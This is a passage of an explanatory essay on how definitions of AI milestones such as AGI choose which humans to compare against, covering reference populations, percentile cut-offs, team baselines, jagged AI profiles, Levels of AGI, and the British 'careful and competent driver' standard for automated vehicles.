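# Choosing the human comparison class in definitions of AI milestones

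## The parts of a human comparison

An AI milestone is a stated level of AI capability, such as beating the world chess champion, whose arrival people forecast or try to verify. Forecasters like milestones because they turn vague disagreements about progress into questions about dates. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*, an essay on forecasting, adds that a well-chosen intermediate milestone gives early warning of a larger development.

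Many of the most discussed AI milestones are defined by comparison with people. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasting, described "human-level AI" as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually has a similar meaning, referring to a machine that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Neither term specifies which people to compare AI with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, examined definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google and concluded that each could refer to the best human at a task, a randomly chosen human, or an average over all humanity. They add that some discussions imply a comparison with many people at once, or with the whole species.

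*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "performs at the level of a human" cannot serve as a theoretical definition because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, which leaves the phrase without a well-defined reference point. A forecaster can still judge whether a milestone has arrived if its definition states which humans to compare against.

### Four choices

The comparison class is the people whose performance an AI must match. Specifying it means choosing the reference population, the cut-off within that population, whether the AI is compared with one person or many, and the conditions under which those people work.

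The reference population is the group that the compared people come from, such as all adults or practising lawyers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want the sample to cover the full range of human ability, but also to have skills that people usually acquire through schooling. Even this modest requirement excludes a large part of the world's adults. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers instead tend to test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. A claim of "human level" then depends on the benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and on who took it.

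The cut-off is the point in that population's results that the AI must reach. The median is the middle result, with half the people scoring below it. A result's percentile is the share of the population that scores below it, so a lawyer at the 90th percentile outscores 90 in every 100 lawyers, and the median is the 50th percentile. The median depends on the population, since the median adult and the median lawyer would get very different marks in a law exam. If the cut-off is the highest score in a sample, testing another hundred people may raise it. Burnell and colleagues considered asking an AI to match the highest score in their sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

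Another part of a human comparison is the number of people. When several people work together or pool their answers, their result is a group baseline, and the method of pooling can decide the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists, in eight teams of four or five, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. The AI model o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on the benchmark, beat the average team. It lost to a combined score, calculated from the same teams' answers, that counts every problem at least one team solved.

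The conditions include time, preparation, instructions, pay and tools. A person who works with tools, the internet or AI systems is an assisted human, and may do far better than the same person working unaided. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of the judgement that AI systems bring to research experiments, illustrates how much detail a usable description needs. Its developers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and wrote a short literature review, knowing only the outline of the problem they would face. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same limits on computing power and clock time and with the same AI model, Opus 4.8, as coder. The rules barred AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task. Because the developers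 reported these conditions, readers can dispute them, for example by objecting that the best of two attempts is not a high bar for "expert".

A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of a comparison class on a given set of tasks. A definition can specify its class carefully and still lack a baseline. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* pointed out that Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal for grading AGI by levels offered no way to establish the human skill levels it relied on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report nearly all the parts of a human comparison: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, which summary statistic it used, and what resources the participants had.

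The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. AI Snake Oil's sceptical essay *AGI is not a milestone* observes that whether a system satisfies some definitions of AGI can depend on how narrowly the tasks are defined and how broadly the relevant group of people is defined.

### One score, five comparisons

The figures in this example are invented. An AI scores 70 out of 100 on a test of professional skill, and the test's owners also have scores for five possible comparison classes.

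| Comparison class | Score (invented) | Does an AI that scores 70 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 40 | Yes, with 30 points to spare |
| Typical worker in the occupation | 65 | Yes, with 5 points to spare |
| 90th-percentile professional | 85 | No, 15 points short |
| Best individual | 97 | No, 27 points short |
| Team | 99 | No, 29 points short |

The claim "The AI has reached human level on this test" is true in the top two rows of the table and false in the other three. Two people who agree on every number could therefore bet on the claim and both say they had won.

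Changing the population from adults to workers, while keeping the cut-off in the middle, raises the bar from 40 to 65. The AI still passes, but by so little that working conditions could change the result. If the workers took the test from memory, and their usual reference manuals would have added six points, the typical worker would score 71 with the manuals and the AI would fail. Moving the cut-off for workers from the middle to the 90th percentile raises the bar by another 20 points. Replacing the best individual with a team adds only two, partly because the test's maximum of 100 leaves a team almost no room to score above its best member. The gap could be much wider on a project that takes months.

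*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) covers a data science competition with 29 teams, in which the organisers also entered AI systems working alone. Three AI agents would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th, with overall scores between 0.382 and 0.510, while the median participant scored 0.156. All three remained well below the top participants in every domain. It would be accurate to report either that the agents beat the typical entrant or that they lost to the experts. GPT-4o, an older model that the organisers only prompted for answers, also beat the median with a score of 0.183, so doing better than the median entrant was not much of an achievement in this competition.

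### Why jagged profiles raise the stakes

A loose comparison between people often does little harm, because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. An employer can therefore infer something from a good exam result about abilities the exam didn't test. The same inference is unsafe for machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that scores about as well as a person on a human test can't necessarily do what that person can do.

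AI systems have jagged profiles, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The model scored 13.2 on a competition mathematics exam, against a human average of 6.24, and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, against a human average of 64.2%. Given the spread of human scores, and assuming they follow a bell curve, the model is in about the top 3% in mathematics and the bottom 16% in visual reasoning. Averaging the two positions puts it about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the human mean. "Slightly better than the average person" is therefore a correct summary of the model overall, but it does not describe its performance in either area.

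The people in this example differ too. Morris and colleagues treat the mathematics sample as experts and the puzzle sample as ordinary people, so "top 3%" and "bottom 16%" are positions on two different scales. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which charts AI against people on six benchmarks, also uses different human comparisons. It compares AI with generalist physicians working without a search engine for medical diagnosis, and with subject experts for graduate-level science. For household tasks and simulated office work, the human score is assumed to be 100% because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. The paper warns that scores are not comparable across rows. Readers who miss the warning will see a jagged line for AI against a single "human" level, although that level means different things in different fields.

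People are also better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. Current models don't follow it. One explanation, from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026), is that progress concentrates in skills for which training data and evaluation metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. If that is right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI, and a high position in one field is weak evidence of a high position in another. The weak spots also change from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the same series, scored 75% on the visual puzzles, above the human average.

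A total score can hide a serious weakness. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded AI models on ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-5, a 2025 model, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with the same zero for memory and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

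Jaggedness also means that a modest comparison class can set a very demanding milestone. If a definition requires an AI to be at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first system to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them, because it can't qualify until its weakest skill reaches human level. AI Impacts made this point in 2014 and suggested that such a machine might look "very super-human". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts the same even when the bar is the median human on most cognitive tasks. Requiring only that an AI be "competitive with a human overall" makes the milestone too easy to meet. As AI Impacts noted, companies will already pay more for some machines, such as a microscope, than for a worker, and in that sense those machines qualify.

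In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the policy researcher Toner explains why this mattered less in the past. If AI had moved smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate, it might have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time. Jagged systems can meet some definitions long before others. She notes that serious people have declared AGI achieved several times since April 2025, while others think it is a decade or more away.

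### What the definition is for

The right comparison class depends on what the milestone is for. Existing definitions are mainly used to mark cognitive parity, predict the replacement of workers, or predict automated research. Hendrycks and colleagues name and define a separate milestone for each purpose.

A cognitive parity milestone marks when a machine matches the breadth and proficiency of an ordinary human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for this milestone and compare the machine with a well-educated adult. Running costs and the labour market are irrelevant to this comparison. Gaps in the machine's abilities matter a great deal, since a system that cannot form new memories lacks an ability that nearly every adult has.

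For predicting whether AI will replace workers, the relevant comparison is with the people who now do the jobs, at their current wages. Hendrycks and colleagues define "replacement AI" as AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more affordably than people. But an AI can replace workers without matching the quality of their work. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that takes over all hairdressing with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. An AI can also match workers without soon replacing them. An AI Snake Oil essay argues that AGI is not a milestone, because a true milestone, like the first nuclear explosion, is unmistakable and has immediate effects, whereas AI changes the economy only as firms and institutions adopt it, over decades. Even if adoption is faster than that, it is a separate step, so a test score can show that an AI matches the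 typical worker but not when employers will start using it.

For automated research, the relevant population is the small group of people who design, build and test AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI "recursive" if it can run the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly better AI. This compares the AI with everyone whose work the cycle requires more than with any one researcher. An AI that is strong in only a few fields may matter early, and its weakness in unrelated fields hardly counts. Morris and colleagues point out that models that excel at coding could speed up AI research even if they remained poor at having new research ideas. Knowing when AI will match the median adult is therefore little help to someone worried about automated research. AI Snake Oil expresses doubt that self-improving AI would transform the world quickly,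 but still calls for early warning systems for it and says that either AGI or self-improvement could arrive well before the other.

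## Choosing which people to compare with

Someone who knows what a milestone is for still has to choose which people to compare the machine with. Published definitions range from an ordinary adult to the best specialist alive. In surgery, a machine that can't operate at all already matches the median adult, who can't remove an appendix. But if the machine has to match the world's best surgeon, the standard is one that nearly every practising surgeon would fail to meet.

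| Comparison class | What the AI must match in surgery | Purpose the class suits |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Almost nothing | Judging abilities that nearly everyone has |
| Well-educated adult | Almost nothing beyond school biology | Judging whether a machine has the breadth of a human mind |
| Typical worker in the occupation | A surgeon in the middle of the profession | Predicting the replacement of workers |
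| Skilled professional | An experienced surgeon | Judging access to rare skills, including dangerous ones |
| Best individual | A surgeon whom almost no colleague equals | Marking when a machine has overtaken everyone in one field |

### The median person

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* that critics took this to mean AGI would effortlessly replace people of middling skill and intelligence.

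Altman's phrase refers to two populations. The "median human" is the middle of everybody, whereas a person "you could hire as a coworker" has been selected for a particular job. The two may be much the same for warehouse work, but they differ for surgery, because the median human isn't qualified to be a surgeon.

The blogger Miessler, in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, understands Altman to mean a person of median IQ (100). He objects that a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist needs a higher IQ, perhaps 120. He thinks the important part of the definition is that an employer can hire this person to learn anything. On that reading, the bar for surgery rises from zero to whatever a median adult could do after years of training. Nobody knows how high that is, because medical schools select their students, so there are no results for median adults who trained as surgeons.

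The median adult is a sensible standard for abilities that people acquire without special training, such as following a conversation or finding things in an unfamiliar house. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) describes a test of this kind from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. A machine with expert knowledge of medicine might fail this test, though most adults would pass. The median adult is nearly useless as a standard for skilled work, because the median adult can't do most skilled tasks.

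A commentary in *Nature* in 2026 used an ordinary human standard to argue that human-level intelligence is already here. Its authors are Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, they understand general intelligence as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They then remove requirements that no individual person meets, including perfection and mastery of every subject. What remains is evidence in three tiers:

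- The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation.
- The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

The four authors conclude that leading language models already meet the first two tiers. Chen, the lead author, puts it this way: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

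Some critics do apply a double standard. They withhold the word "intelligent" until a machine is perfectly reliable or makes a revolutionary discovery, which is more than they would ask of a colleague. The second tier is also well beyond what a median adult could do, so the case doesn't rest only on easy tests.

The weak point is how the commentary excuses the machines' failings. The authors answer the complaint that language models invent facts by saying that people have false memories. They answer the complaint that the models have no body by saying that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Each failing is matched to different people, so a machine that has all of the failings at once may resemble nobody. And if any one person's limitation excuses the same limitation in a machine, the cut-off is in effect the least able human who still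 counts as generally intelligent, which is well below the median.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). His view and the commentary's both concern the models of early 2026, but they may differ partly because they use different comparison classes. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis describing AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". No individual can do every such task, so his standard is closer to what humanity as a whole can do.

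### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The ten mental abilities they assess come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. Designers of the main clinical intelligence tests use the same classification, so Hendrycks and colleagues could adapt existing human tests for machines.

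Comparing AI with educated people, rather than the median adult, gives a test of general knowledge the agreed body of facts it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues limit these facts to what most well-educated people know or have at least encountered. They reject two more demanding standards: the combined knowledge of all educated people, which they call superhuman, and the specialised know-how that people sell at work. They write that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It also leaves out physical skills.

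Surgery therefore falls outside the definition by design. A machine could get full marks without being able to perform surgery, just as a history professor is a well-educated adult who can't perform it. This exclusion is reasonable if the question is whether a machine has the range of an ordinary educated mind, but it would be a serious defect in a forecast about hospital jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

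A harder problem is that their test may demand more than their definition. Sample questions include the net force on an object moving at constant velocity, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the use of contrapposto (a stance with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Many educated people could answer one or two of these, but very few could answer all four, and the full test also covers calculus, musical judgement and reaction time. A machine must succeed in every area to score 100%. If hardly any educated adult would score 100%, the standard is a combination of several well-educated adults rather than one. Anyone who uses this comparison class can check this by giving the full test to a sample of graduates and publishing their total scores.

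"Well-educated" also needs a definition, since the upper secondary schooling that Burnell and colleagues require is a much lower standard than a university degree.

### The typical worker

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly compared machines with people at work. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a later survey, quotes their definition, which requires a machine to be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

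Read literally, Müller and Bostrom's definition has the same flaw as one that uses the median adult. The typical human can't work as a surgeon, so any machine does the job at least as well. They presumably meant a typical member of each profession, so a machine would have to match a surgeon of average ability. "Typical practitioner" would have made this clear. "Most human professions" is also imprecise, since a machine could qualify without doing surgery at all. The phrase doesn't specify whether a profession with a thousand members counts as much as one with ten million. If it does, a machine could qualify while most of the world's workers remained better than it at their jobs.

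The 2017 survey deliberately set a higher bar. According to AI Impacts, the wording used in 2016 and again in 2022 places the milestone at the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This changed "most professions" to "every task" and "at least as well" to "better", and added cost. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt.

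The phrase "human workers" doesn't specify how skilled the workers are. One respondent may picture a machine that performs surgery better than the average surgeon, and another a machine that performs it better than every surgeon. Both readings fit the wording, but the second compares the machine with the best individual rather than with workers in general.

A definition meant to predict the replacement of workers has to mention cost. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that is human-level at any price from one that is human-level at a human price, and gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. An AI surgeon at that price would match the typical surgeon but wouldn't replace any surgeons. It could still matter to someone who worries about what a capable AI might do to acquire resources, because it could be harmful despite its expense.

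Specifying which workers AI is compared with would settle only some of the arguments about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level". It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions, but adds that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

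### The skilled professional and the best expert

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets a higher standard. Its short briefing *AGI* uses the term for AI that can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including complicated projects that last for months. The comparison is with people who are good at each kind of work. The definition excludes performing surgery, which is physical, but includes diagnosing patients and planning operations, which the AI must do at an expert level.

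The briefing then discusses severe risks, for which an expert standard makes sense. One is that AGI could give expert guidance to someone who wants to develop a biological weapon. Neither the median adult nor most well-educated adults can develop one, so a machine that only equals them doesn't add to the danger. The danger depends on whether the machine can supply skills that few people have.

"Expert" is one of the vaguest words in these definitions. An expert surgeon could be anyone with a surgeon's licence, a consultant with twenty years' experience, or the person to whom other surgeons send their hardest cases. OpenAI's charter instead refers to systems that "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work, which is vaguer still. Google DeepMind addresses the problem in its *Levels of AGI* scale by naming several cut-offs among skilled adults.

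A definition that requires matching the single best expert sets a clear upper limit, but if "human-level surgery" means the level of the world's best surgeon, almost no human surgeon performs at human level. The best surgeon also varies by operation, since the leading heart surgeon is unlikely to be the leading eye surgeon. Applied across many fields, the standard requires the combined abilities of many specialists, which no one person could equal.

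Comparing a machine with the best person works best for a narrow activity with a reliable ranking. In chess the best player is easy to name, and beating that player shows that the machine has overtaken everyone. Most occupations have no such ranking. Patients also accept surgeons who aren't the best in the world, as long as they have met a professional standard and come to work fit to operate.

### Why British law chose a careful and competent driver

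Legislators have had to choose a human comparison class for driving. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to set out principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely (section *Statement of safety principles*, 2024). The principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

There were other candidates. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles published in June 2026, gives the history. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, put three standards to the public:

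- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In 2022, the commissions recommended that the government decide. When ministers then proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

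The argument against comparing self-driving vehicles with the average driver is that the average includes bad driving. The Department for Transport explains that "average drivers" covers people who have the skill but don't always take care, as well as people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020. A vehicle that only equalled the average would therefore be as dangerous as a population that includes drunk drivers. Participants in public workshops accepted the careful and competent driver more readily as the standard once they understood that it is higher than the average.

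The department also considered setting a higher standard. It found no definition of a driver who is better than careful and competent, and many of the behaviours people suggested for such a driver were ones they had also suggested for a careful and competent driver. A proposed United Nations regulation uses nearly the same wording as "careful and competent", so a stricter British rule would add requirements for manufacturers and probably delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The draft therefore sets equivalence with careful and competent drivers as the minimum.

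During the consultations, people suggested requiring vehicles to drive like the safest few per cent of human drivers, or to have a set percentage fewer collisions. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for practical reasons. Serious collisions are rare, so small British trials involve far too little driving to give a statistically sound result. Safety also varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures would also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide before the vehicle goes into service.

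Instead, the draft describes a careful and competent driver as one who controls the vehicle, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts safely with other road users and adapts to the conditions. Examiners can look for these behaviours in simulations and on test tracks. Under the draft, a manufacturer that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. This defines a reference population by how people drive, without ranking them. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

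This approach has drawbacks. Workshop participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and the government's earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. The department also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will have as few accidents as careful drivers, and only later monitoring can confirm that.

The best available figures compare automated vehicles with a different class of driver. The American operator Waymo reported that, over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The Department for Transport treats this as evidence that Waymo's vehicles outperform the average driver. It says only that Waymo's separate comparison with an "ideal" driver, who is never distracted or tired, may come close to the legal standard. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government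 that comparisons with human drivers as a whole can hide differences in experience, impairment and conditions.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI surgeon that needed permission to operate. A regulator could compare it with qualified surgeons who are rested and follow accepted procedure, which excludes the median adult and surgeons who haven't slept. The British standard is less convenient for forecasters because it sets no numerical threshold, so two people betting on when an AI will meet it would need to agree on who will judge whether it has.

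### Whether any human class can define generality

Some researchers argue that "human-level" fails as a definition of general intelligence whichever people are chosen for the comparison. One reason is that people differ from one another. *The Relativity of AGI* adds that even a representative human, if everyone agreed on one, would not be generally intelligent. People fail at large calculations that are trivial for a computer, and they do well at conversation because they have adapted to a world full of it. The paper therefore calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison".

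Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, develop this into an argument against AGI as a goal. They respond to two claims about human generality. The first is that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things. They reply that the same person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humanity as a whole is general, because some person can specialise in any given task. They reply that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, shows how far human specialisation in chess can go, yet programs that are not particularly difficult to write play far better. He is good at chess only by comparison with other people. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots, and that a definition that ties generality to people, such as the one based on a well-educated adult,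 therefore contradicts itself.

In December 2025, when LeCun was making the same case in public, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but maintains that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. He argues that with enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

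Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument here, at least for anyone writing a milestone. Nobody can test what a mind could learn with unlimited resources, though the question may be important to a theory of intelligence. Any test of a machine has limited time and a limited budget.

A better reply is that "general" never meant "able to do everything". According to Johnson, Chen and his co-authors point out that people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, and nobody counts this against human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues answer the complaint that they are arguing about a word by saying that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They add that believing human intelligence is general has led researchers to try to imitate people when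 machines could do useful things that people can't.

That may be a good reason for researchers to choose another goal, but it is a much weaker reason to stop comparing machines with people. Someone can ask when AI will match the typical surgeon without claiming that surgeons are general, and the answer matters to surgeons and patients. The formal scheme in *The Relativity of AGI* is compatible with such a question. It requires anyone who claims AGI to state the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the machine may use. Whoever defines AGI must also set performance thresholds, and can base them on the results of a named group of people.

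Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early in development. They also define their proposed replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", by comparison with humans. It is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They leave the meaning of "useful" open and would measure the intelligence by how fast it learns. Learning speed is a real alternative to a list of test scores, and it fits Miessler's idea of a colleague who can learn any job. But they don't specify which humans the machine must exceed. To date its arrival in surgery, someone would first have to decide whether it must learn to outdo the typical surgeon or the best one.

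## Writing a percentile definition

A percentile sets the level of human performance a machine must match, for example that of the typical surgeon or the best one. The number means very little unless the writer also specifies whose results are included, which tasks they come from, and whether the machine must reach the cut-off on every task or only on a combined score.

Suppose a machine beats 95% of surgeons at diagnosis, 80% at planning operations and 20% at managing aftercare. It is above the median on two of the three tasks and on the average of all three, but a hospital that relied on it for aftercare would get worse results than most surgeons achieve. The machine is "as good as the median surgeon" if the cut-off applies to most tasks or to the average, but not if it applies to each task.

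A percentile definition also needs a rule for tied scores. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put OpenAI's model at the 85th percentile on an American school biology exam, although the model got the highest possible mark, because 15% of the people who took the exam got the same mark. If a percentile counts only the people who score lower, nobody can get above the 85th percentile on that exam, so no model could reach a milestone set at the 90th.

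### The cut-offs in *Levels of AGI*

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the cut-offs in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* scale, which grades systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow systems the paper places there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
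| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles above the Emerging level refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, this means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The restriction avoids comparing a machine surgeon with the median adult, who cannot perform surgery.

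But someone then has to decide who counts as having the skill, and that choice changes the median. The median chess player with a tournament rating would beat most people who know the rules. The paper applies its own standard loosely. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model's pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". Most people draw badly, and the stated standard, the 90th percentile of people who have the skill, would have required a comparison with good illustrators.

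The scale is also vague about breadth. A "Competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most" cognitive tasks. In one place, Morris and colleagues say a system would earn the rating by passing a majority of the tasks in a future benchmark. In another, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and decline to name a figure. A system that reaches the median on 70 tasks out of 100 would qualify on the first reading but fall well short on the second.

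"Levels of AGI" sensibly doesn't require a system to reach the chosen percentile on 100% of tasks, because individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. It also calls for testers to keep adding new tasks, because no fixed list could cover everything a general system can do. A changing list suits a research programme better than a forecast, since a system could qualify one year and lose its rating the next without changing. A forecaster who borrows the scale should fix both the list of tasks and the required share before anyone bets.

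### Ten faculties instead of a list of tasks

Burnell and colleagues use a fixed list of ten mental faculties rather than tasks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers compare the AI system with the whole sample of adults with upper secondary schooling and calculate the percentage it outperforms, which gives ten percentiles instead of a single grade.

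They interpret three profiles. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anybody in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because even a good sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability.

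Testers still have to combine the results of many tasks into one score for each faculty, and the protocol doesn't specify how. Memory, for example, covers knowledge of facts, memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to do something later, and discarding information that is out of date. With a simple average, a system that knew an enormous number of facts but couldn't remember the previous day's events might beat the median person on memory. Burnell and colleagues also point out that an AI can give very different results when it repeats the same task, so a definition should specify whether the AI's average or best attempt counts.

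### Why the median on everything is a high bar

Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties, even though that sounds like a description of an ordinary person. How few depends on how strongly the faculties are correlated.

If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, a person would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, or (1/2)^10, of scoring above the median on all ten and passing. If the scores were perfectly correlated, anyone above the median on one faculty would be above it on all of them, and half the population would pass.

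The truth lies somewhere between, since people's mental abilities tend to go together. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The answer is then exactly 1 in 11, and it needs no calculus:

- Write a person's score on faculty *i* as G + E*i*. G is a general ability that contributes to all ten scores, and E*i* is specific to that faculty. G and the ten E's are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero.
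- G supplies half of the variation in every score, which gives each pair of scores a correlation of 0.5. The median score on each faculty is zero.
- A person passes if G + E*i* is above zero for every faculty. This is the same as saying that −G is lower than all ten of the E's.
- A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so −G behaves like one more draw from it. That makes eleven independent draws from one curve, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that −G is the lowest is 1 in 11.

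Higher cut-offs have no such neat solution, but numerical integration of the same model gives approximate answers.

| Cut-off on all ten faculties | Scores independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1 person in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 10 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

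The 0.5 is an assumption, not a measurement of how strongly these ten faculties correlate in people. But for any plausible value, "the median on every faculty" is still well above what most people can do.

This affects how to describe a system that passes. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians matches "at least 50% of the human sample". That is right for each faculty separately. But if a system sits exactly on all ten medians and the correlation is still 0.5, then by the same symmetry only 1 person in 11 scores below it on everything, and 1 in 11 scores above it on everything. The other 9 in 11 beat it on some faculties and lose to it on others. Their description of the 99th-percentile profile is more accurate. At most 1% of people can beat that system on any given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one.

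A definition meant to describe an ordinary person could apply the median to an overall score, though this would hide a weak faculty. Or it could keep a cut-off on every faculty and lower it. With a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, half of the population would pass if each cut-off were at about the 14th percentile. Requiring at least the 14th percentile on everything is therefore roughly as demanding for a person as requiring at least the median overall, although it sounds weaker.

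### How many people the tail requires

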